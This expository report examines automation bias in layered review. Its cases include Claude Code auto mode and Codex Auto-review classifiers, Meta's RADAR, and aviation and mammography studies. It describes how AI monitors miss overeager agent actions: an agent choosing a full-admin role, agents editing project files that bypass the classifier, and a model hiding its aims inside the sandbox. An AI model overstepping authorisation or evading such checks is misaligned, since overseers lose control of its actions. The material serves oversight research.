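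To interpret the rate, the company has to know which proposals were dangerous. Laux and Ruschemeier see the same obstacle to enforcing Article 14, because automation bias is hard to prove when nobody can establish the right decision. The company can solve this by planting proposals whose correct answer it already knows. It could add 20 harmful deletions to the engineer's queue, mark them as passed by the checker, and make sure that the deployment service cannot run them. An engineer who misses 50 of every 1,000 harmful proposals should let about one of the 20 through. If 15 get through, the checker's output is controlling. The company would need to repeat the test periodically, because an engineer who reads carefully in the checker's first month may not do so after a year in which it has seldom been wrong.

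## Automated approval in coding agents

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, which write, run and change software at a user's request. Their users once had to approve risky actions themselves or switch the checks off. Both agents now have a mode in which a language model decides whether to approve those actions. This is the automatic approval in the last row of the database company's table. Both companies have published error rates, which can replace the invented figures in the argument about baselines.

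### How users handled the prompts

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a figure of 97% by August 2026. Most requests are probably for harmless commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed and only 3% of individual requests. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex, although a plan also gives users more to disagree with than a single command does.

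By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules cover any code run through a language such as Python, and such code can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with the word "python".

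Manual approval was therefore a different baseline for different users. Some read each request, some approved nearly all of them, and some never saw the most important ones.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode sorts each action into one of three tiers.

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do commands that the user has covered with a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode suspends the broad rules, because with them in force the classifier would never see the commands that can do the most damage.
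2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. Anthropic's reason is that developers can review them through version control, which records every change to a project's files.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and tasks that the agent hands to other agents.

The classifier is itself a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's original description) and works in two stages. The first stage outputs only "block" or "allow", under an instruction to err towards blocking. If the output is "allow", the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision.

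Two checks in a row sound stricter than one. Here, though, an action runs if either stage allows it, so the second stage can only release actions that the first has stopped. It works in the opposite direction to a veto, and the error rates move accordingly:

| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms. On the 10,000 actions covered by the first column, the second stage cut refusals from about 850 to about 40.

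Those 10,000 actions came from Anthropic employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The miss rates come from 52 real actions in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic took these from sessions where an employee refused the action or where the problem was discovered later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and with so few cases the true miss rate could be well above or below 17%. Anthropic also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the organisation, and the full classifier missed 5.7% of those.

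The classifier must decide whether an action is dangerous and whether the user agreed to it. It starts from more than 20 rules about what to block, such as destroying data or switching off logging, and then considers exceptions and the user's wishes. Under the current rules in Anthropic's documentation, the agent may overwrite a project's shared history if the user explicitly asks for that, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". The built-in rule against sending data outside applies whatever the user asks, and an organisation can add other rules that users can't override.

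In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, an engineer who asked for a tidier pull request had not necessarily agreed to lose a colleague's work.

To judge consent, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and text planted in a web page or file can't reach the classifier directly through the results. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's set of overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages along with the explanations and results, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

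The drawback is that the classifier can't check some facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing information. For example, it now receives the current state of the project's files before the agent runs a command that might discard unsaved work.

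When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task without working around the refusal. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If it is running without a user interface, it stops.

Anthropic reports that one of its staff asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier stopped the agent because the role went far beyond the request.

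### Auto-review in Codex

Codex relies first on a sandbox. In its default mode, the agent can read files, edit files in certain folders and run local commands, but it has no network access. An action that would cross one of these limits needs approval. With Auto-review switched on, the request goes to a second Codex agent, which only decides whether the action should run. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that only the approver changes and the sandbox limits stay the same.

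Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the process with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of 3. The ratios depend on the kind of work and how the sandbox is set up.

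The reviewer had no part in the outcome of about 93% of the actions. The sandbox protects everything outside it, but not the folders the agent may edit. OpenAI's documentation recommends setting the sandbox's boundary carefully before relying on the reviewer. It also warns that broad rules, such as allowing every Python command, often remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to guard.

OpenAI's reviewer reads more than Anthropic's classifier. It receives a condensed record of the session that includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. This reviewer could see that job abc123 came from a real search, but it could also read the agent's own explanation of why cancelling the job is fine. Anthropic's classifier did worse when it received this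 kind of extra material, but that result doesn't show how OpenAI's reviewer would do without it.

Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved in a sample of internal sessions from March 2026. The remaining 0.9% is roughly a false-alarm rate, but only if the users were right to approve those requests. Some of the refusals may have been correct, because users sometimes approve things they don't understand, and Trębacz and colleagues list fatigue and lack of expertise among the reasons.

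OpenAI measured misses on artificial cases because its ordinary work contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer refused 90.3% and missed 9.7% of a set of overeager actions that would have transferred data unintentionally, weakened security or done something irreversible. The 17% miss rate for Anthropic's auto mode comes from real incidents, so comparing the two rates doesn't show which product is safer. Anthropic's classifier did much better on artificial cases than on real ones.

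As in Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for a refusal, and repeated refusals end its current turn. The user can then approve a refused action for one retry. The reviewer, which approves actions in the user's place, also checks the retry. It takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

Both companies also tested their systems against deliberate attacks, and some of the attacks succeeded.

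### Comparing the classifier with people

Anthropic published two comparisons with manual approval in August 2026. The first resembles the planted proposals that the database company could use to test its engineer. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

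The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it allowed. The share of dangerous commands the testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it is harder to say how far it applies to ordinary users, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. An engineer responsible for a live database would probably read commands more carefully, though the 97% approval rate among real users suggests that many would not. Anthropic, which sells the product that performed better, also designed the study and chose the commands.

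The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study did not test the kind of doubtful case that the classifier had most trouble with among the 52. Anthropic did not publish how often the testers and the classifier refused harmless commands in the study, so their rates of false alarms can't be compared.

The second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

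The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which weakens this evidence. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 24 involved serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 24. If they flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total (both invented figures), the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally harmful. Ruling out this explanation would require knowing how many sessions each mode had and whether the systems flagged both modes in the same way. People who choose manual approval may also do riskier work.

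### Tests by outside researchers

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on the doubtful cases that the tester study left out. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were easy to get wrong. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but the system also contains similar jobs that the agent must leave alone. For each task, an answer key listed the items the agent was allowed to touch. The tasks ran in isolated environments with simulated tools.

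The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model compared each one with the answer key. A person rechecked 50 of the model's judgements and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Dangerous ones let through | Harmless ones refused |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that did not | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

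The last row follows from the design of auto mode, which lets edits inside the project folder run without a check. In these tasks, the folder contained files that recorded which jobs or stored objects existed. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited those files directly. It was using the tool it had, not trying to avoid the classifier. Even with a perfect classifier, the whole pipeline would have missed 51 of 142 dangerous actions, or 36%.

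Ji and colleagues stress that the 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They designed their tasks to put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, which ordinary work rarely does as consistently. They also tested only one model, once per task, in April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Their result still matters to the database company, because "Delete the unused accounts" is this kind of request and a file of customer settings inside the project folder would be this kind of record.

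Ji and colleagues also ran the same tasks with all permission checks off. The agent completed 29.7% of them safely, compared with 32.8% in auto mode, a difference of about four tasks. On this workload, the classifier added a little caution, but it also blocked some work that the user had authorised.

An approver can't always tell what a command will do from its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. They built an approver that first runs each command in a sandbox, examines what changed, and then keeps the result or restores the previous state. On 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with their approver and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as its classifier,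 so the result reflects auto mode's design more than Anthropic's product. Restoring the sandbox can't recall data that has already left it, so Wu and colleagues cut off network access while the commands run.

### Who approves what, before and after

The table shows who has to approve an action in each arrangement, leaving aside any special rules that the user has written.

| Action | Manual approval | Checks off | Automated approval |
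|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code edits a project file | User | Nobody | Nobody |
| Claude Code runs a command that changes something | User | Nobody | Classifier |
| Codex works inside its sandbox | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Codex goes outside its sandbox | User | Nobody | Reviewer agent |

Both systems are more cautious than running with the checks off, which allows every action. In Codex, automated approval also restores the sandbox, which is disabled when the checks are off. Compared with manual approval, though, both systems move authority from a person to a model, so an action the user would have refused can run.

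Claude Code makes some file edits without approval from either the user or an automated checker. Version control lets someone inspect these edits later, so it serves as an audit. This is often good enough for program code, because the developer can undo a bad edit before anyone uses the code.

A person's approval may also come later. Engineers at Adobe and Nuro let Claude Code work in auto mode and then review the finished pull requests, according to Anthropic. This review protects the code, but it can't undo a deletion the agent made while working. A change can also now reach the main branch, the shared version of a project, before any person has read it, unless the repository requires someone's approval. Anthropic's original list of actions to block included pushing changes straight to the main branch. The current rules in its documentation allow this by default for the repository the agent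 is working in, though the classifier still checks what the changes contain.

Whether the transfer makes users safer depends on how well they reviewed commands before. Of 1,000 dangerous commands like those in the tester study, all would run with the checks off, about 864 with reviewers like the testers, and about 110 with auto mode. The engineer in the first example would miss 50, so for someone that careful, switching to auto mode would more than double the number that run. That engineer's miss rate is invented, and it might not hold after 50 requests in a row.

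The volume of work can also change. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its Team and Enterprise customers complete about 25% more pull requests. If the agent does more work, a checker with the same miss rate will let through a greater number of dangerous actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as a research preview on the company's Team plan and described it as a safer alternative to skipping permissions. The company's engineers added that a 17% miss rate would be a substantial improvement for someone who had been running without checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who had been carefully approving every action. Auto mode was meant for people who had been running without checks, and for tasks where the effort of careful approval wasn't worth the small gain in safety.

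The baseline then changed as auto mode spread. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) offered it as an option to customers using Claude Code through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, and that administrators of Enterprise accounts would get notice before the same change applied to their accounts. A default also reaches people who had been approving actions carefully. For them the relevant baseline is manual approval, which is why Anthropic's case for the change depends so heavily on the tester study, despite its limits.

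Claude Code can run tasks, called *routines*, with no user present. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a routine that starts a new session in Anthropic's cloud normally begins in auto mode, and the user doesn't choose the mode. If the classifier keeps refusing, the run waits until someone opens it and answers.

A setting determines whether Codex uses Auto-review. OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026, and by the end of that month it accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop version processed inside OpenAI.

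Both companies warn against relying on their systems too much. Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The August announcement argues that auto mode is safer than a typical user, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues say more generally that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

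Anthropic's warning covers the database company's deletions. If the company used Claude Code, it could keep the engineer's authority by writing an "ask" rule for commands that change the production database. Claude Code applies these rules before the classifier, and they require a person's decision even in auto mode. The classifier could then handle the many less consequential commands, and the engineer would have fewer requests to read.

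### Meta's RADAR

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system Meta uses to review finished code changes. RADAR can add some of them to the shared code without human review. Meta built it because AI had made code easier to write but not to review. In a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% and the size of a typical change roughly doubled, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

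A change written by an AI agent normally has to pass three layers of checks. Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, such as code subject to financial-reporting controls, and sources of changes that Meta hasn't vetted. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Changes from agents with a good record qualify only if their risk scores are in the lowest 50%, and changes from other agents only if theirs are in the lowest 20%. Finally, a language model reads the code. It must classify every part as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person. Approved changes wait for a set time, during which someone can still reject them.

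Each of RADAR's three layers can veto a change, but together they replace the human approver. Using RADAR is therefore more cautious than accepting every AI-written change, but it gives the system the authority that a colleague would have if they reviewed each one.

People who write code themselves can also use RADAR, with stricter limits. By default, only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk scores qualify. The author can release a qualifying change immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change meets further criteria, nobody has to review it.

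RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to the shared code by the time Adams and colleagues reported on it. Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and their rate of production incidents was one fiftieth as high.

Most of that difference could come from selection, because RADAR takes the easy changes and leaves the hard ones to people. In an example that Adams and colleagues give of the risk model's sorting, the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause incidents. That group would cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the other 90%, whoever reviewed them. RADAR's fixed rules and its language model then remove more of the doubtful cases. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that their figures don't show cause and effect. A fairer test would send a random half of the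 changes RADAR approved to human reviewers as well, then compare incidents between the two halves.

Meta also relaxed the risk threshold, from the lowest-scoring 25% of changes to the lowest 50%. Adams and colleagues saw no decline in safety afterwards, though other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. One organisation within Meta set the threshold for AI-written changes so loosely that the risk model in effect no longer filters them, and the organisation relies directly on the language model instead. Although RADAR's diagram still shows three layers there, only the language model can stop a faulty change that falls outside the fixed exclusions and passes the automated tests, unless someone objects during the delay.

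## How people and models lean on a check that has passed

Meta's loosened risk threshold is a setting that anyone can look up, but there is no such record of how carefully an engineer reads. If the database company's engineer starts to skim proposals because a model has already passed them, the company loses part of a safeguard without anyone deciding to remove it.

### How much attention the company can afford to lose

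Let h be the share of dangerous proposals that the engineer misses when working alone, and c the share that the checker misses. Let h′ be the share that the engineer misses among the dangerous proposals that the checker has passed. Without the checker, harm gets through at the rate h. With it, a dangerous proposal has to get past the checker and then past the engineer, so harm gets through at the rate c × h′. The checker makes matters worse only if c × h′ is larger than h, which is the same as

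h′ > h / c

With the error rates from the first example (h = 5%, c = 7.7%), h / c is about 0.65, so the company is better off with the checker unless the engineer misses more than about 65% of the dangerous proposals that the checker passes. If the checker misses fewer dangerous proposals than the engineer does alone, h / c is above 1, and adding the checker can't increase the total number missed, however inattentive the engineer becomes.

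That leaves room for a large loss of attention, but c is an average over all kinds of error. The checker cannot detect some kinds at all because it lacks the necessary information, such as a customer's contract. For those, c = 1, the threshold is h, and any loss of attention lets more errors through.

Suppose the agent makes 100 dangerous errors. The checker misses 10% of one kind, which accounts for 90 of them, and all of another kind, which accounts for the other 10. The engineer misses 30% when working alone and 80% of what the checker has passed. The figures are invented:

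| Errors | Number | Missed without the checker | Missed with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind the checker usually catches | 90 | 27 | 7.2 |
| Kind the checker cannot detect | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 15.2 |

Total misses fall by half, so a manager who counts incidents will see an improvement. But if an undetectable error causes 20 times the loss of a detectable one, the total loss rises from 87 units (27 + 3 × 20) to about 167 (7.2 + 8 × 20). The total loss rises at any ratio above about four. At a ratio of 20, it rises if the engineer misses more than 42% of the errors the checker passes, which is not far above the original 30%.

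If h′ exceeds h, the engineer may be reading less carefully, or the proposals that slip past the checker may also be harder for a person to judge. Experiments that test people on the same cases with and without an automated aid isolate the first cause.

### When an aid gives no warning

The psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published the classic experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

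The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported these averages as 41% and 3%. The aid could not catch these events, so c = 1, and students who had it missed them more than ten times as often as students who did not.

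Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. As in the worked example, the total was better but the result was much worse on the events the aid failed to catch. Whether the aid is worth having depends on how much harm comes from missing those six events.

The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of the six on average, or 65%.

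The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, so blind faith does not explain these results. On average, they guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to miss more events. This suggests that telling the engineer that the checker makes mistakes will change little, since the engineer probably believes that already.

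The students had little at stake, but professionals have made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning system gave a false engine-fire message. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. The pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

An obvious remedy is to add a second person, and Skitka's next experiment tested this by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot helped monitor the displays. Some students were told that they could verify the aid's output, some that they had to, and some were also told about the errors that people tend to make with such aids. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

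None of this had a detectable effect on the events that the aid failed to announce, of which participants missed an average of 1.85 out of six. Training about the errors did help with false instructions. Students who received it followed 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reached the same conclusion in the published paper. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so they were not fully attentive second readers, but an engineer's colleague has other work too.

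Training did not reduce the error that matters most when a checker can only veto, because such a checker misleads the engineer mainly by failing to veto. If the approval screen shows a green "safe" label whenever there is no veto, the checker's output becomes more like an instruction to approve, which exposes the engineer to both kinds of error.

Another common suggestion is to make people answerable for the outcome. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried this with airline pilots and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. The company can write into the engineer's job description that the engineer is responsible for every approval, but it should not expect this to lower h′.

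### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists who read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) do a job much like the engineer's. They look through many cases to find a few dangerous ones, increasingly after software has analyzed the images.

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

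| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine, but notes that the AI was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to a deployed tool. The table also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not with having no suggestion.

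Taib, Partridge and colleagues came closer to measuring both h and h′ in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from England's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool missed 14 of the cancers. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median detection rate on those 14 was 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

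That puts h at about 0.29 and h′ at about 0.61 on the same images. The estimate is rough because there were only ten readers. Everyone read without the tool first, so something other than the tool might have changed between the two readings. However, any effect of having seen the images before should have helped the second reading.

When the tool had missed a cancer, readers also fixated on slightly fewer points per second (0.44 instead of 0.47) and spent slightly less time on each (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). These changes are tiny compared with the fall in detection, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it. However, averages over a whole image could also hide a larger change around the cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes another study, in which radiologists with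 AI support spent more time on the areas that the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Their accuracy improved overall, as one would expect if most cancers are in the flagged areas.

The tool's false alarms did not make readers in the English study less accurate. On healthy breasts that the tool had wrongly marked, they gave the correct all-clear 39% of the time with the tool and 21% without it. Alarms seem to prompt a second look, though this may depend on the reader's experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the very experienced readers' share stayed at 63.3%.

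### Reading less for good reasons

Many accounts describe these results as over-reliance. Alberdi (2009) objects that the word can mislead people about the causes and lead them to favour training and new procedures, which do not address every cause. At least two of the causes would also affect a conscientious engineer.

One is that reading less can be the sensible response to a working checker. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models someone who checks drafts for faults, and the model fits the engineer well enough to be useful. If a fault is present, the chance of not yet having found it shrinks exponentially with the time spent looking. The reader weighs each extra minute against the cost of letting a fault through. Under these assumptions there is a threshold fault rate below which checking isn't worthwhile:

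threshold = average minutes to find a fault / (cost of a missed fault − cost of fixing a found one)

When the fault rate is above the threshold, the best checking time is the average time to find a fault multiplied by the natural logarithm of (fault rate / threshold). A reader who follows this rule lets faults through at exactly the threshold rate, however good or bad the drafts are.

In Lijo's example, finding a fault takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it counts as a loss of 600 minutes. The threshold is 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. If 100 of the agent's next 1,000 proposals are dangerous, an engineer without a checker should spend about 12.3 minutes on each proposal and will miss 8.5 of the dangerous ones. If a checker stops 90 of the dangerous proposals and lets every harmless one through, the engineer faces 910 proposals, of which 10 are dangerous, and should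 spend only 1.3 minutes on each. The engineer will then miss 7.7 of those 10.

The checker caught 90% of the danger, but the harm that gets through has fallen only from 8.5 to 7.7. Almost all the benefit has turned into saved time, about 186 hours. This helps a company that wanted to spend less on review, but it makes deletions very little safer, even though the engineer has done nothing wrong.

If the engineer wrongly believes that the checker stops 99 of the 100 dangerous proposals, rather than 90, the expected danger falls below the threshold and it makes sense for the engineer to read nothing. All ten that the checker missed then get through, which is more than before the company had a checker. The exact figures depend on Lijo's formula for how quickly people find faults, but Lijo proves that, whatever the formula, overrating the earlier step never leads to more checking or fewer missed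 faults.

The other cause is that dangerous proposals become rare. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it appears less often, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that missed cancers rise as prevalence falls. In the example, the checker cut the share of dangerous proposals in the engineer's queue from one in 10 to one in 91. The engineer may therefore get worse at spotting them, even without trusting the checker or trying to save time.

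A filter that removes harmless cases has the opposite effect, because dangerous cases then make up a larger share of what remains, but the gain can be small. Wolfe estimated that if 0.4% of screened women have cancer, removing half of the queue as harmless would raise the share among the rest only to 0.8%.

### Adding a reader and replacing one

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if they disagree, further readers arbitrate. Programmes have tried adding AI in two quite different ways.

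Ng and colleagues (2023) studied AI as an extra reader. Two radiologists read the mammograms as usual. The AI then examined the mammograms of women they were about to send home, and another human reader reviewed the ones it flagged. The AI could add recalls for further tests but could not cancel any. In terms of the database example, the risky action is sending a woman with cancer home, which the AI can veto but never authorise. The extra step found cancers that the radiologists had missed, but it also led to more recalls.

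In this design the radiologists also finish before the AI's verdict exists, so it can't influence them. They might still become less careful over the years because they know another check follows, and a pilot cannot rule that out. The database company would get the same order by placing the checker after the engineer, who would then review the original mix of proposals, in which dangerous ones are less rare. The drawback is that the engineer would also have to read everything the checker would have refused.

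The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI as a partial replacement for the second radiologist. It randomly assigned women either to standard double reading or to a process in which an AI score determined how many radiologists would read the mammogram. In the AI group, most women got one reader and the highest-risk women got two, and the radiologists could consult the AI's marks. The AI process found more cancers than double reading with far fewer readings, and the trial's latest results show no increase in cancers that appear between screening rounds.

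MASAI is good evidence that replacement can work, because it measured the whole process, including any change in how the radiologists read once they saw the AI's score. A trial that measures the combined effect of c and h′ makes it unnecessary to know them separately. But the result is specific to the software, radiologists and threshold tested. If the AI can only add recalls, the veto rule's guarantee holds even for a poor AI, as long as the radiologists keep reading as they did before. When the AI replaces a reader, safety depends on the AI's own performance, and an AI that does well on average may still be worse than the replaced reader at detecting one kind of cancer.

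Studies that simulate replacement from old records give weaker evidence than a trial. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the system cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. But the first readers in those records had worked without the AI, so the simulation in effect assumes that h′ equals h.

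*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) covered 50,000 women and had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 disputed cases. After arbitration, AI plus one radiologist performed no worse than two radiologists, within a 5% margin. This result includes how the arbitrators responded to the AI, but not any change in how the first reader works.

In the most extreme case, no person reviews what the AI has passed, so h′ is 1 and every miss is final. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* tested this arrangement on eye images. Detection fell significantly for two of three diseases, diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration. Making the AI more cautious recovered part of the loss for diabetic retinopathy but little for macular degeneration, even though people then had to review many more images.

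### When the reviewer is a model

Two studies from 2026 suggest that models also rely on earlier checks, so a company may not avoid these problems by replacing the tired engineer with a second model.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in C and C++ functions. Each function came in two versions, one with a known flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it. The model also received notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes were true. Others were false reassurances that a missing safety check was present, or false warnings that an existing check was missing. The model could have refuted every false note by reading the function.

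One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true, but 64% when they gave false assurances about the same lines. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, and four found significantly fewer flaws, with drops of 13 to 19 percentage points. False warnings didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. They sometimes improved it, because the model looked for the missing check and found it.

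This closely resembles what happened to the mammogram readers, and the likely reason is easier to see here. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to check each claim, it refuted false claims of both kinds about equally often, at 79% and 76%. It could catch most of the false assurances, but usually didn't check them unless asked. However, one Alibaba model disputed assurances more often than warnings, and claims of either kind can have little effect on the answers of models that call almost every function flawed.

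Liu and Gao also tried several remedies on the same model:

| Remedy | Flaws found despite false assurances |
|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify, first test | 64% → 82% |
| The same, on new functions | 38% → 45%, possibly chance |
| Judge first, then see the notes | up 5 points |
| Check each claim in a separate call, then show which ones failed | 54% → 66% |

Liu and Gao found that presenting assurances as unverified claims worked very well on the functions they used to select this method, but less well on other functions. Having the model judge before it read the notes helped little. This is somewhat surprising, since they cite earlier work in which people relied less on an AI after first making their own decision. A model that reconsiders after reading the notes may still give up a correct judgement. In the screening design that Ng and colleagues studied, by contrast, the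 readers' decision to recall a woman stood whatever the AI found. If the company has its reviewer judge first, it should probably count that first judgement as a separate vote and not invite the reviewer to revise it.

Separate verification performed best in a test whose hypothesis Liu and Gao had fixed beforehand. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could be due to chance. Deleting the assurances left the miss rate under false notes unchanged and lost some of the benefit of true ones.

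Lijo's experiment tested how a reputation for accuracy, rather than a passed check, affects a reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs, each with nine figures, and could look up the company accounts behind them one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each wrong figure that reached the client as 600 minutes. Of the 40 briefs, 12 (30%) contained one wrong figure. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it was told the true error rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and let through 9 of the 12 wrong figures.

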